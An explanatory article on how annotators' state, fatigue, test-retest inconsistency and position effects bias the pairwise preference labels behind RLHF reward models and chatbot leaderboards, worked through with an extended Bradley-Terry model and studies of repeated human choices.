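# How annotators' state and the order of comparisons bias pairwise preference data

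## What a pairwise preference label is assumed to measure

A pairwise preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person, called the annotator, judged to be better. Developers of large language models collect large numbers of these labels because many of the qualities they want from a model, such as clarity or tact, cannot be checked against an answer key.

Developers use the labels to fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score and so stands in for the annotator while the language model continues training. Operators of public leaderboards use them to rank finished models. Both uses rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, and on the common-baseline assumption, which usually goes unstated. This is the assumption that annotators judge every comparison by the same standard, regardless of which answer was on the left, what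 they had read before it, or how tired or upset they were.

### How annotators produce the labels

The modern method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and game-playing programs. Contractors watched two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal, or declared them impossible to compare. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. A clear choice put all the weight on the chosen clip, a tie split the weight evenly, and the researchers left incomparable pairs out of the data.

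*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied the method to a broad range of written tasks. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, which gave six pairs from four answers and 36 from nine. Because those pairs overlap heavily, the reward model overfitted after a single pass when the researchers shuffled them into one pool, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt together. The 36 labels from a nine-answer ranking also come from one person at one sitting, so that person's state can affect all of them. Contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons.

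Annotation interfaces differ in whether they allow a tie. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale, used by Anthropic for early Claude models, that has no midpoint and so forces the annotator to favor one response. Most developers then reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected". Slight and strong preferences therefore get the same training label, which is a problem here because the annotator's state and the order of comparisons can change slight preferences most easily.

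*Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced the public website that is the best-known source of preference labels for leaderboards. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one, calls it a tie, or rejects the pair as "both are bad". The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote. These annotators are volunteers with their own questions, whereas the InstructGPT contractors passed a screening, received written instructions, and shared a chat room with the researchers.

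### The Bradley-Terry model

The model gives each answer a latent score, an unobserved number for its quality. Write $q_A$ and $q_B$ for the latent scores of two answers. The chance that an annotator prefers A is then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(q_A - q_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_A - q_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The same statement in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B, is simpler: the log-odds equal $q_A - q_B$.

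*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the psychological model behind the logistic formula, known as a random-utility model. The annotator perceives each answer's latent score with some random error and picks the answer that seems to score higher. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the logistic formula. The model assumes that the errors are independent from one comparison to the next and favour neither side.

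To train a reward model, developers adjust the network so that its scores make the recorded choices likely. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, they minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score. This loss is small when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one.

Leaderboards apply the formula to whole models instead of single answers. *VisionArena* (2024), which ranks models that work with images, describes the calculation as a logistic regression in which each vote is coded +1 for the model shown first and −1 for the model shown last. The regression has no constant term to capture a general lean towards the first answer, so any such lean ends up in the models' scores or in the unexplained remainder. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), the Arena method counts a tie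 as half a win and half a loss.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that such a ranking is sound only if pairs are sampled without bias and chains of comparisons link all the models. These conditions concern which pairs annotators compare, not the state annotators are in when they compare them.

### The parts of the common-baseline assumption

The assumption has four parts, and any one can fail while the others hold.

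- Left and right are interchangeable. If an annotator would choose an answer on the left, the same annotator would choose it on the right with the same probability.
- Earlier comparisons do not matter. A mediocre pair gets the same verdict after a brilliant pair as after a dreadful one.
- The standard does not drift. A label from March means what a label from October means.
- The annotator's state does not matter. State here means a passing condition such as tiredness, attention, mood or stress.

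Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the assumed "stable target", in which each pair has one fixed probability of preferring one answer and every label is a noisy draw from it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, object to the belief that the interface either makes no difference or already draws out people's true preferences. Their experiments used sequences of moves in a simulated driving task, not written answers. Training people changed which statistical model their choices fitted, while rewording the question did so only in some settings. They conclude that a preference label is closer to a survey response than to a reading of something fixed.

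The broadest challenge comes from Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method that uses reward models. Ghafouri and colleagues split the usual reading of a label into three claims: the annotator has a preference between the answers, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Most of the debate has been about the third claim, but they argue that the first two come before it. They also grant that the usual reading is a fair approximation where the criterion is clear, people's views are stable and the interface does not distort them, and that many comparisons with an obvious winner plausibly meet these conditions.

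### One equation for the ways it can fail

A longer version of the Bradley-Terry formula has a place for each failure. Let $L$ and $R$ stand for the left and right answers and $s$ for the annotator's state. The log-odds of choosing the left answer are

$$\eta = a(s)\,(q_L - q_R) + b(s)\,(f_L - f_R) + p + c$$

and the chance that the record shows "left" is

$$P(\text{left}) = (1 - \lambda)\,\sigma(\eta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

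The plain Bradley-Terry model is the special case where $a = 1$ and everything else is zero. The equation organizes terms that researchers have mostly studied separately, and it is not a fitted law.

The multiplier $a(s)$ is the annotator's sensitivity, meaning how sharply they respond to a difference in quality. Kaufmann and colleagues call it the rationality coefficient. At a very high value the annotator always picks the better answer, and at zero the choice is random. They suggest that it may change with fatigue and treat estimating it as an open problem, since labels alone do not determine it. For example, doubling $a$ and halving all the latent scores gives the same predictions.

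Sensitivity can also differ between pairs, so a single fixed $a$ is a simplification even before annotators' state is considered. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes by giving each kind of pair its own multiplier. For two versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times what the models' scores implied, which would turn a predicted 70% into 76%. In one case, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. The paper's explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so the comparison is cleaner. However, the multiplier for versions falls to about 1.2 when ties are included, and differences between voters could produce some of the same pattern.

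In the term with $b(s)$, $f$ is the amount of some feature, such as warmth or length, and $b(s)$ is the extra weight that an annotator in state $s$ puts on it. An annotator's ordinary liking for warmth belongs in the latent score, so $b(s)$ measures only the change from it and is zero in the ordinary state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk generalize this idea by letting the whole latent score depend on state. Their paper states a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but does not measure such a shift in preference data.

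The position term $p$ is positive when the annotator leans towards the left answer and negative when they lean towards the right. The carry-over term $c$ is the total effect of earlier comparisons on the current one, and its sign depends on what those comparisons were.

The last parameter, $\lambda$, is the lapse rate, the share of comparisons that the annotator answers without regard to the content. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people respond at random 10% of the time, reasoning that human error does not vanish when one option is far better. With $\lambda = 0.1$, even a far worse answer wins 5% of its comparisons. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that uses simulated annotators, instead flips a share $\epsilon$ of the labels. This is equivalent to a lapse rate of $\lambda = 2\epsilon$, so flipping 5% of labels has the same effect as answering 10% of comparisons at random. Its simulated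 annotators can also differ in sensitivity and give more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning.

For simplicity, only $a$ and $b$ are written as depending on $s$. Tiredness might well raise the lapse rate or strengthen a bias toward one side, and drift over months can change any of the terms.

### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose an annotator is in a foul mood and everything looks worse. In the simplest case the mood takes the same amount $m$ off both latent scores. The difference becomes

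$$(q_L - m) - (q_R - m) = q_L - q_R$$

and the mood has gone. The probability of choosing the left answer is what it would have been on a good day. Had the annotator rated each answer separately, say from one to seven, both ratings would have dropped, and an answer that happened to meet a cheerful annotator would have looked better than an equal answer that met a gloomy one. The same holds for lasting severity. A harsh marker and a lenient one who order answers alike produce the same preference labels.

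Pairwise comparisons contain no information about the general level of quality, so an annotator's general severity cannot distort them. For the same reason, a reward model trained on comparisons has no fixed zero point. The InstructGPT paper notes that adding a constant to every reward leaves the training loss unchanged, so its researchers had to set the level by hand, giving human-written answers an average score of zero.

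Arena votes offer something close to a field test of cancellation, because voters comparing two answers can also make an absolute judgement by choosing "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. They model the voter as rejecting both answers when the better one falls below a threshold. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean of 17.1%. In 2024, when the data are densest, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). A rising threshold does not guarantee a stable share, because it changes which comparisons end in a decisive vote, and the share would have moved if the comparisons that dropped out had been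 unlike the rest. The result therefore fits cancellation but does not prove that it holds for each vote.

The shift must also be equal for both answers to cancel out. Chen and colleagues allow that a voter may become harder to please by reading more closely and finding more flaws. If closer reading reveals three errors in one answer and none in the other, the difference between them changes, which can change the label.

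### What does not cancel

An annotator with a sensitivity of one chooses the left answer 73% of the time when it is better by one unit of latent score. The table shows the effect of five changes to this case, each made alone. The sizes of the changes are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Change in the annotator | Calculation | Chance of choosing left |
|---|---|---|
| Both latent scores fall by 1 | log-odds stay at 1 | 73% |
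| Sensitivity halves | log-odds 0.5 × 1 | 62% |
| Extra weight of 0.4 on warmth, and the right answer is one unit warmer | log-odds 1 − 0.4 | 65% |
| Lean of 0.4 towards the right side | log-odds 1 − 0.4 | 65% |
| Lapse rate rises from 0 to 20% | 0.8 × 73% + 10% | 68% |

Lower sensitivity and more lapses pull every probability towards 50%, which makes the better answer's lead look smaller but doesn't reverse it. Extra weight on a feature is more dangerous because it can put the worse answer ahead.

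Consider two equally good answers, the left one warmer by a single unit. In the ordinary state the log-odds are zero and the choice is even. Now suppose that strain or loneliness makes the annotator respond more to warmth, and adds 0.4 to the log-odds. The chance of choosing the warmer answer becomes

$$\frac{e^{0.4}}{1 + e^{0.4}} = \frac{1.49}{2.49} \approx 0.60$$

When two answers are equally good, the 0.4 shift raises the warmer answer's win rate from 50% to about 60%. If the cooler answer is slightly better, by 0.3, the warmer one still wins about 52% of the time. If the warmer answer is already better by three units, the same shift only raises its win rate from 95% to 97%. An annotator's state therefore affects labels most when the answers are close in quality, as they often are when both come from one model, or from a new version and the old one.

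The two 65% rows show that, within a single comparison, a preference for one side of the screen is as strong as a preference for warm answers. The side preference mostly averages out over many comparisons if each answer appears equally often on each side. Shuffling positions does not remove the preference for warmth, because that preference depends on the answer and not on where it appears.

The matching rows also show why labels without context, however many, cannot reveal which term influenced the choice. Separating the terms requires the same pair in both orders, the sequence in which the annotator saw the items, and the time since the session began. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that the available datasets usually include the prompt, the answers and the choice, often a timestamp, and only sometimes an identifier for the annotator. Hours worked, breaks taken and earlier material seen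 are mostly missing.

### Random and directional error, passing states and lasting differences

A disturbance matters in a large dataset only if it pushes labels consistently in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from annotators in a shifted state, and that state changes the probability of preferring an answer by $\delta$, the average changes by $f\delta$. In the warmth example, with a quarter of the labels affected, the average goes from 50% to about 52.5%. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions would only measure this wrong value more precisely.

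If the shifts go in both directions and centre on zero, two equal answers stay at 50% on average, and more labels bring the estimate closer to that figure. When one answer is better, though, the shifts pull its average probability of being preferred towards 50%. Suppose mood adds one unit to the log-odds half the time and subtracts one the other half. An answer that is better by one unit then has probabilities of 88% and 50%, which average 69%, compared with 73% without the shifts. The average falls because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends, so random shifts look like a loss of sensitivity to the difference between answers.

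Annotators at one vendor may work the same shifts and read the same distressing material, so their errors resemble one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the effect with 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, one label each, and a correlation of 0.1 within groups. The labels then carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. These figures are assumptions, since nobody has directly measured this correlation among annotators of preference data. The correlation widens the uncertainty around the average shift but does not by itself change that average.

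Lasting differences between annotators are a separate problem. One annotator may always prefer brief answers and another thorough ones, whatever their mood. In the equation, each has a different set of latent scores, and no value of $s$ can reconcile them. Kaufmann and colleagues describe learning either each annotator's preferences separately or the group's average, which is more common. Neither method helps with an annotator who prefers thorough answers in the morning and brief ones by evening.

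Pooled data can look the same whether annotators disagree with each other or each one wavers. Suppose the warmer of two answers wins 60% of the votes. Perhaps 60% of the annotators always prefer it and the rest never do, or perhaps every annotator picks it on 60% of occasions. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same gap of 0.4 to both cases. Asking everyone the same question again distinguishes them. In the divided group all the annotators repeat their answers, while in the wavering group only 52% do (0.6² + 0.4²), if the two occasions are independent. However, repetition can miss annotators who consistently misinterpret the question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful". An annotator who always takes it to mean "informative", when the researchers meant something wider, can give the same answer every time.

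## Whether the same person gives the same answer twice

The simplest check on the common-baseline assumption is to show an annotator the same pair twice. If the two labels differ, something other than the content of the answers affected at least one of them. It may have been position, earlier comparisons, tiredness or chance, and the check does not separate these causes.

### Measuring test-retest agreement

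Test-retest agreement is the share of repeated pairs on which an annotator makes the same choice both times. As in the earlier example of wavering annotators, someone who independently prefers answer A with probability $p$ on each occasion will give matching labels with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This gives expected agreement of 50% for an evenly balanced pair, 68% when $p$ is 80%, and just over 90% when $p$ is 95%. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts frequent mismatches on close pairs, so low agreement alone is not evidence against it. It would be evidence against the model if agreement changed with conditions the model leaves out, such as the time between sessions.

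Some researchers report Krippendorff's alpha instead, which compares the observed disagreement with the amount expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If annotators use two options equally often, 75% raw agreement corresponds to an alpha of about 0.5.

Memory inflates both measures. An annotator who recognizes a pair may repeat the earlier choice without judging the answers again, perhaps to look consistent. If the annotator repeats a share $m$ of earlier choices from memory and makes the same choice on the rest at a rate $A$, the observed agreement is $m + (1-m)A$. If $A$ is 60%, repeating a third of the choices from memory raises the observed agreement to 73%.

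To limit recall, Ghafouri and colleagues advise putting at least 20 other items between the two showings and using separate sessions where possible. A longer gap makes recall less likely but gives the annotator more time to genuinely change their mind. Researchers can also disguise a repeat by swapping the positions of the two answers, although this changes what the test measures. An annotator who always picks the left answer scores 100% for consistency if the positions stay the same and 0% if they swap.

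Self-agreement scores for individual annotators are imprecise. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person, but even with 20, an annotator whose true self-agreement rate is 70% will usually score between 50% and 90%.

### Repeated pairwise choices

Few studies have asked the same person to compare the same language-model answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did so while studying whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

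Sampling error alone puts the overall rate anywhere from about 57% to 78%, and the true uncertainty is wider because only ten people supplied the data. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be chance. The 32% mismatch rate is an upper limit on outright reversals because it includes moves to "about the same", the midpoint of the scale. The pairs were also unusual, because the researchers selected those in which stored memories substantially changed the answer.

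In response, the researchers built their reward model using only the 291 pairs labeled "much better", out of 673 with a clear preference. Developers who merge strong and slight preferences into one label cannot filter their data this way.

The result also matters for quality control. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes using duplicated items to monitor annotators' effort, provided that a fully committed annotator seldom contradicts an earlier label. If people who are trying hard fail to repeat two in five of their slight preferences, that condition does not hold for close pairs, and the monitor would flag honest annotators.

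In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked 14 university students to choose between machine translations, with a "no preference" option. One hundred pairs appeared twice, always in separate sections of the task. The students' agreement with their own earlier answers averaged an alpha of 0.51, against 0.40 for 16 students who rated single translations on a five-point scale. The difference was not statistically significant, though pairwise choices might well be more consistent, because a student who becomes harsher or more lenient overall does so for both translations in a pair.

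Agreement between different students was much lower, with an alpha of 0.24 on the pairwise task, so lasting differences between people probably explain part of the disagreement in such data. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the five most self-consistent students, agreement between them rose to 0.39. This suggests that self-consistency is related to the quality of a person's labels, though five people are too few to be sure. Two years later, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) noted that others had promoted pairwise preferences for summarization and language modeling without evaluating how reliable those preferences were.

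Larger studies exist for moral choices. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. The two experiments had 30 and 82 participants and ran for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs recurred in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' sides and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to spot. In the second experiment, participants departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On controversial pairs, they did so about 10–18% of the time across both experiments.

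Those percentages suggest less inconsistency than the 32% mismatch for chatbot answers, partly because they measure how often a person gives their usual answer rather than how often two of their answers match. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give the same answer on two randomly chosen occasions only about 76% of the time. The second experiment also asked participants to confirm every choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials, so they rarely saw a choice as a mistake when they made it.

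Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who had passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed more often when the choice involved more trade-offs, and when their other choices implied that they rated the two patients almost equally.

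Difficulty therefore affected how consistently people repeated their answers in both kidney studies, and the small chatbot study suggests the same. People repeat other kinds of judgement at comparable rates. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated the same pairs again in reversed order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the aspect of similarity.

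### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who contradicted themselves in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Neither dataset contains pairwise choices in the form the researchers used.

The researchers compared numerical representations of each prompt's meaning to find similar prompts that the same person had scored. The minimum similarity was 0.90 in PRISM and 0.70 in PluriHarms, where annotators never saw the same prompt twice. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of an annotator's typical shift. By this measure, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

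Neither percentage is a test-retest rate. The PRISM search matched prompts, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs also had identical answers. In the other 71, the annotator was scoring different answers, so different scores are not a contradiction. A robustness check in the paper's appendix adds to the doubt. In a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, it found 54.9% inconsistent at the same 0.90 cut-off. The share barely changed when the prompts were identical (54.8%) or when the pool included prompts with a similarity as low as 0.60 (54.0%). If unstable reactions to the same material caused most of the inconsistency, closer matches should have reduced it.

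The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. One researcher judged that three pairs made the same request in different words. On those three, 29% of annotators' paired scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. The other four pairs differed in substance, for example in how graphic the requested description was, so an annotator could correctly score them differently.

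The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 PRISM cases in which one person scored the same answer, from the same model and to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by hand:

- They attributed 25 cases (57%) to non-attitudes, which are responses from people who have no view to report. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
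- They classed 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. A guarded reply about whether Kanye is a good role model received 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
- Four (9%) looked like errors in carrying out the task. In one, a chatbot merely repeated the user's message and received 47 and 1.
- The last case seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion about a political statement.

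The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how often people answer inconsistently. Calculating that rate would also require the number of identical repeats that received similar scores. The sorting criteria also partly determined the results. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, and all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes.

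Because these are ratings, some of the inconsistency would cancel in a pairwise comparison. The annotator who gave a greeting 10 and later 100 may have used the scale differently each time while still ranking any two answers the same way. The inconsistency in the Kanye case is less likely to cancel, because someone who is penalizing evasiveness that day will mark down an evasive answer more than a direct one. The data do not show how much of the inconsistency is of each kind.

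#### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects collective verdicts. For each PluriHarms annotator, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within one harm theme, such as privacy, by the variance within random groups of that person's ratings to get an inconsistency ratio. Annotators below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. The correlation between the ratio and annotators' average harm rating was −0.65.

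The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators, using a score of 50 to separate harmful from harmless. They report that removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

However, the ratio does not use repeated items. An annotator who considers some privacy requests trivial and others serious will give varied ratings within that theme without changing their mind. The link with leniency is also only a correlation. Unstable judgement might lower scores, or strict annotators might condemn a whole theme while lenient ones distinguish between its prompts. In the second case, removing "inconsistent" annotators would remove the lenient point of view from the data.

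In the appendix's simulation, 17 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent half was kept, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half was kept. Some verdicts are evidently close enough to flip under either selection. Repeating the simulation with random halves would show how many flips are unrelated to inconsistency.

#### Inattention and richer noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation, because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and perform consistently on unambiguous items. They add that inconsistency varies with the wording and type of content, and that demographic, political and psychological traits explain almost none of it. These findings make a small group of careless annotators an unlikely cause, but they do less to rule out occasional lapses in attention. A person can pass every check and still skim a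 greeting, and if people skim dull content more, inattention would also vary with content type.

Another objection is that a better noise model, with separate parameters for annotators and items, could account for these errors. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available but argue that different kinds of response need different treatment. They would exclude or give less weight to a response with no preference behind it. A preference that depends on the wording still carries some information, and they would respond to it by improving the question. They also argue that standard noise models handle the lean toward leniency badly, but this argument is weaker because it relies on the correlation from PluriHarms.

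### Failing to notice a swapped choice

Choice blindness is a failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for it in preference annotation. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of preference labels. After half of their choices, participants saw a new page with a single answer, labeled as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify choosing it. For each participant, four of these pages showed the rejected answer instead.

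Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star. When shown the rejected answer instead, the participant praised its accuracy and cited a detail that appeared only in that answer.

The swap happened after the participant had chosen, so it shows how poorly people monitor their own choices. This makes the kidney study's confirmation step less reassuring, because people who overlook a swapped answer might also overlook their own mistake. The result does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong, or that participants would choose differently if they saw the pair again.

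Some participants who did not report the swap still remembered something about their original choice. In 69 of the 200 trials, the justification matched the answer they had originally chosen, while in 42 it matched the swapped one. Another 71 justifications were too vague to match to either. The page did not show the two answers side by side, and some people may have noticed a problem but not thought it worth reporting. Language models did the initial coding of the justifications, although Wu reports manual checks.

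Participants' original choices agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The choices and labels came from different people, so this figure reflects both lasting differences in taste and instability in each person's choices. It also does not show which label was better. Wu leaves test-retest stability to future work.

### Noise, constructed preferences or no preference

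Researchers disagree about how to interpret answers that change. The random-utility view behind the Bradley-Terry model holds that the annotator has a preference and reports it with some error. On this view, someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and developers can reasonably train on it. Answers are more stable when the choice is easy, which fits this view because a small error can reverse a close choice but rarely a clear one.

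The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking of their options and construct a preference when someone asks for one. In experiments on preference reversals, people choose one option over another but give the rejected option a higher numerical rating. If preferences form this way, the interface and the surrounding material help determine them and can push many annotators in the same direction.

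Ghafouri and colleagues accept the random-utility reading when an annotator weighs legitimate considerations differently on different occasions. They reject it when the answers vary with surface wording or presentation order, because a reward model would then learn those features as if they were human values. Wu similarly argues that averaging many labels can reduce random noise but not errors caused by the way annotators are asked. The swapped-choice experiment does not test this claim, because every participant had chosen before the manipulation began.

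In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time. He concluded that many respondents had no opinion and had answered anyway. Such answers are called non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues think annotators also give them when they must judge content they have no reason to care about.

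It is hard to tell from pairwise labels whether an annotator has no view or has read both answers closely and finds them equally good. Either annotator may choose each answer half the time, which gives a test-retest agreement of 50%, and the Bradley-Terry model correctly assigns the two answers equal latent scores in both cases. Ratings are more informative because someone who finds an answer adequate should give it a similar score each time.

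Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's moral choices in each session and found that the models' predictions agreed less as the gap between sessions grew. If people had fixed preferences and made independent errors, their choices should be as consistent across two weeks as across two days. Most of the pairs were new each time, so fading memory of earlier answers cannot alone explain the pattern. Some of the instability in these moral choices appears to be a change in how people decide.

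Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions, while others varied without a clear direction. Those who moved to a simpler rule may have come to believe in it through practice, or may have used it to finish sooner. Keswani and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from choices alone why people changed, but a developer needs to know the reason to decide whether to follow the earlier answer, the later one or neither.

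## Position effects within a single comparison

A position effect is a tendency to choose an answer because of where or when it appears within the pair. It can lead an annotator to label the same pair differently on two occasions if the answers switch places. People who read English usually start on the left, so we cannot separate the effects of side and reading order in most data. In the formulas below, the left answer is the one the annotator reads first.

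### Why position could matter

An annotator comparing two long answers has to read one first, then compare their memory of it with the one they have just read. The longer the answers, the more the annotator has to remember. This could favor either answer, because people can forget the first answer's mistakes as easily as its merits. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a set of preference labels, suggests that the later answer may make the stronger impression, a tendency known as recency bias.

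Satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on a good-enough option without looking for the best one, would favor the first answer instead. An annotator who finds the first answer acceptable may choose it after only skimming the second, but has to read on if the first is poor. The size of the position effect would then depend on the overall quality of the pair, which has no effect on preferences in the Bradley-Terry model.

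Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, looked for such shortcuts among 73 crowdworkers who wrote 1,225 reading-comprehension questions. They recorded signs of low effort, such as spending little time or writing few words, and checked whether workers listed the correct answer first or took it from the first or last sentence of the passage. These signs correlated moderately with the workers' scores on puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. The study supports the idea that annotators take shortcuts, but it doesn't show which of two answers they would favor, because the workers were writing questions.

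A much older example comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. People who lift two equal weights one after the other often judge the second to be heavier. Researchers call this the time-order error, and its size and direction vary with the strength of the stimuli and the interval between them. One explanation is that the memory of the first stimulus drifts toward the average of recent ones before the comparison. This is only an analogy for judging written answers, which differ in many ways at once rather than on a single scale like weight.

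Because these mechanisms favor different positions, annotators may not all be biased toward the same side. If half favor the left and half favor the right equally strongly, the dataset can show an equal split between the two even though position has affected everyone's labels.

### The stocking experiment

The best-known demonstration of a position effect in people's choices was accidental. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported two studies in which they had tried and failed to influence shoppers through the smell of clothes. They asked passersby in shops, in what they presented as a consumer survey, which of four items was the best quality, and then why. They used four different nightgowns with 378 people in one study, and four identical pairs of nylon stockings with 52 people in the other.

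In both studies, people chose the right-most article far too often. With the stockings, they chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

The stockings were identical, so a consistent preference among them could only come from position. The four-to-one ratio, or log-odds of about 1.4, is not an estimate for preference labels, because the shoppers had four items in front of them and no real differences to find. Nisbett and Wilson thought that shoppers might have carried over a habit of passing over the garments they saw early in favor of later ones. That would make the result an effect of order, but the study could not separate order from side, because anyone looking from left to right saw the right-most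 pair last.

*Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists studies in which people instead preferred the middle option among pens, chairs, chewing gum, pictures of faces and questionnaire answers. A pairwise comparison has no middle option, so these results do not predict which answer an annotator will favor. They show that the direction of a position bias in one task may not hold in another.

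Psychologists and philosophers have often taken the shoppers' denials as evidence that introspection is untrustworthy. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes this, arguing that researchers have confused introspection on a decision with knowledge of what caused it. The dispute changes little for preference data, because on either view an annotator can sincerely deny a position effect that exists. Annotators may also have reasons to say what their employer wants to hear. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (2023), Gooding, Werner and Cărbune gave six annotators a tool for highlighting words. All six called it useful, including one who had never highlighted anything.

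### Adding an order term to the Bradley-Terry model

Sports statisticians face the same problem when a team plays at home. Davidson and Beaver proposed a solution in 1977. If teams $i$ and $j$ have strengths $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, the chance that $i$ wins at home is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma \pi_i}{\gamma \pi_i + \pi_j}$$

The order term $\gamma$ is the same for every pair. A value of 1 means no advantage, and a value above 1 favors the home team, which in a preference task is the answer on the left. If we write each strength as $\pi = e^{q}$ and the order term as $\gamma = e^{p}$, the log-odds are $q_i - q_j + p$. This is the earlier general equation with only the position term $p$ added to the plain Bradley-Terry model.

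One order alone cannot separate content from position, but two orders can. Let $d = q_A - q_B$ be the true lead of answer A over answer B. The log-odds of choosing whichever answer is on the left are

$$\eta_1 = d + p \quad \text{(A on the left)}, \qquad \eta_2 = -d + p \quad \text{(B on the left)}$$

Half the difference gives the content and half the sum gives the position effect:

$$d = \frac{\eta_1 - \eta_2}{2}, \qquad p = \frac{\eta_1 + \eta_2}{2}$$

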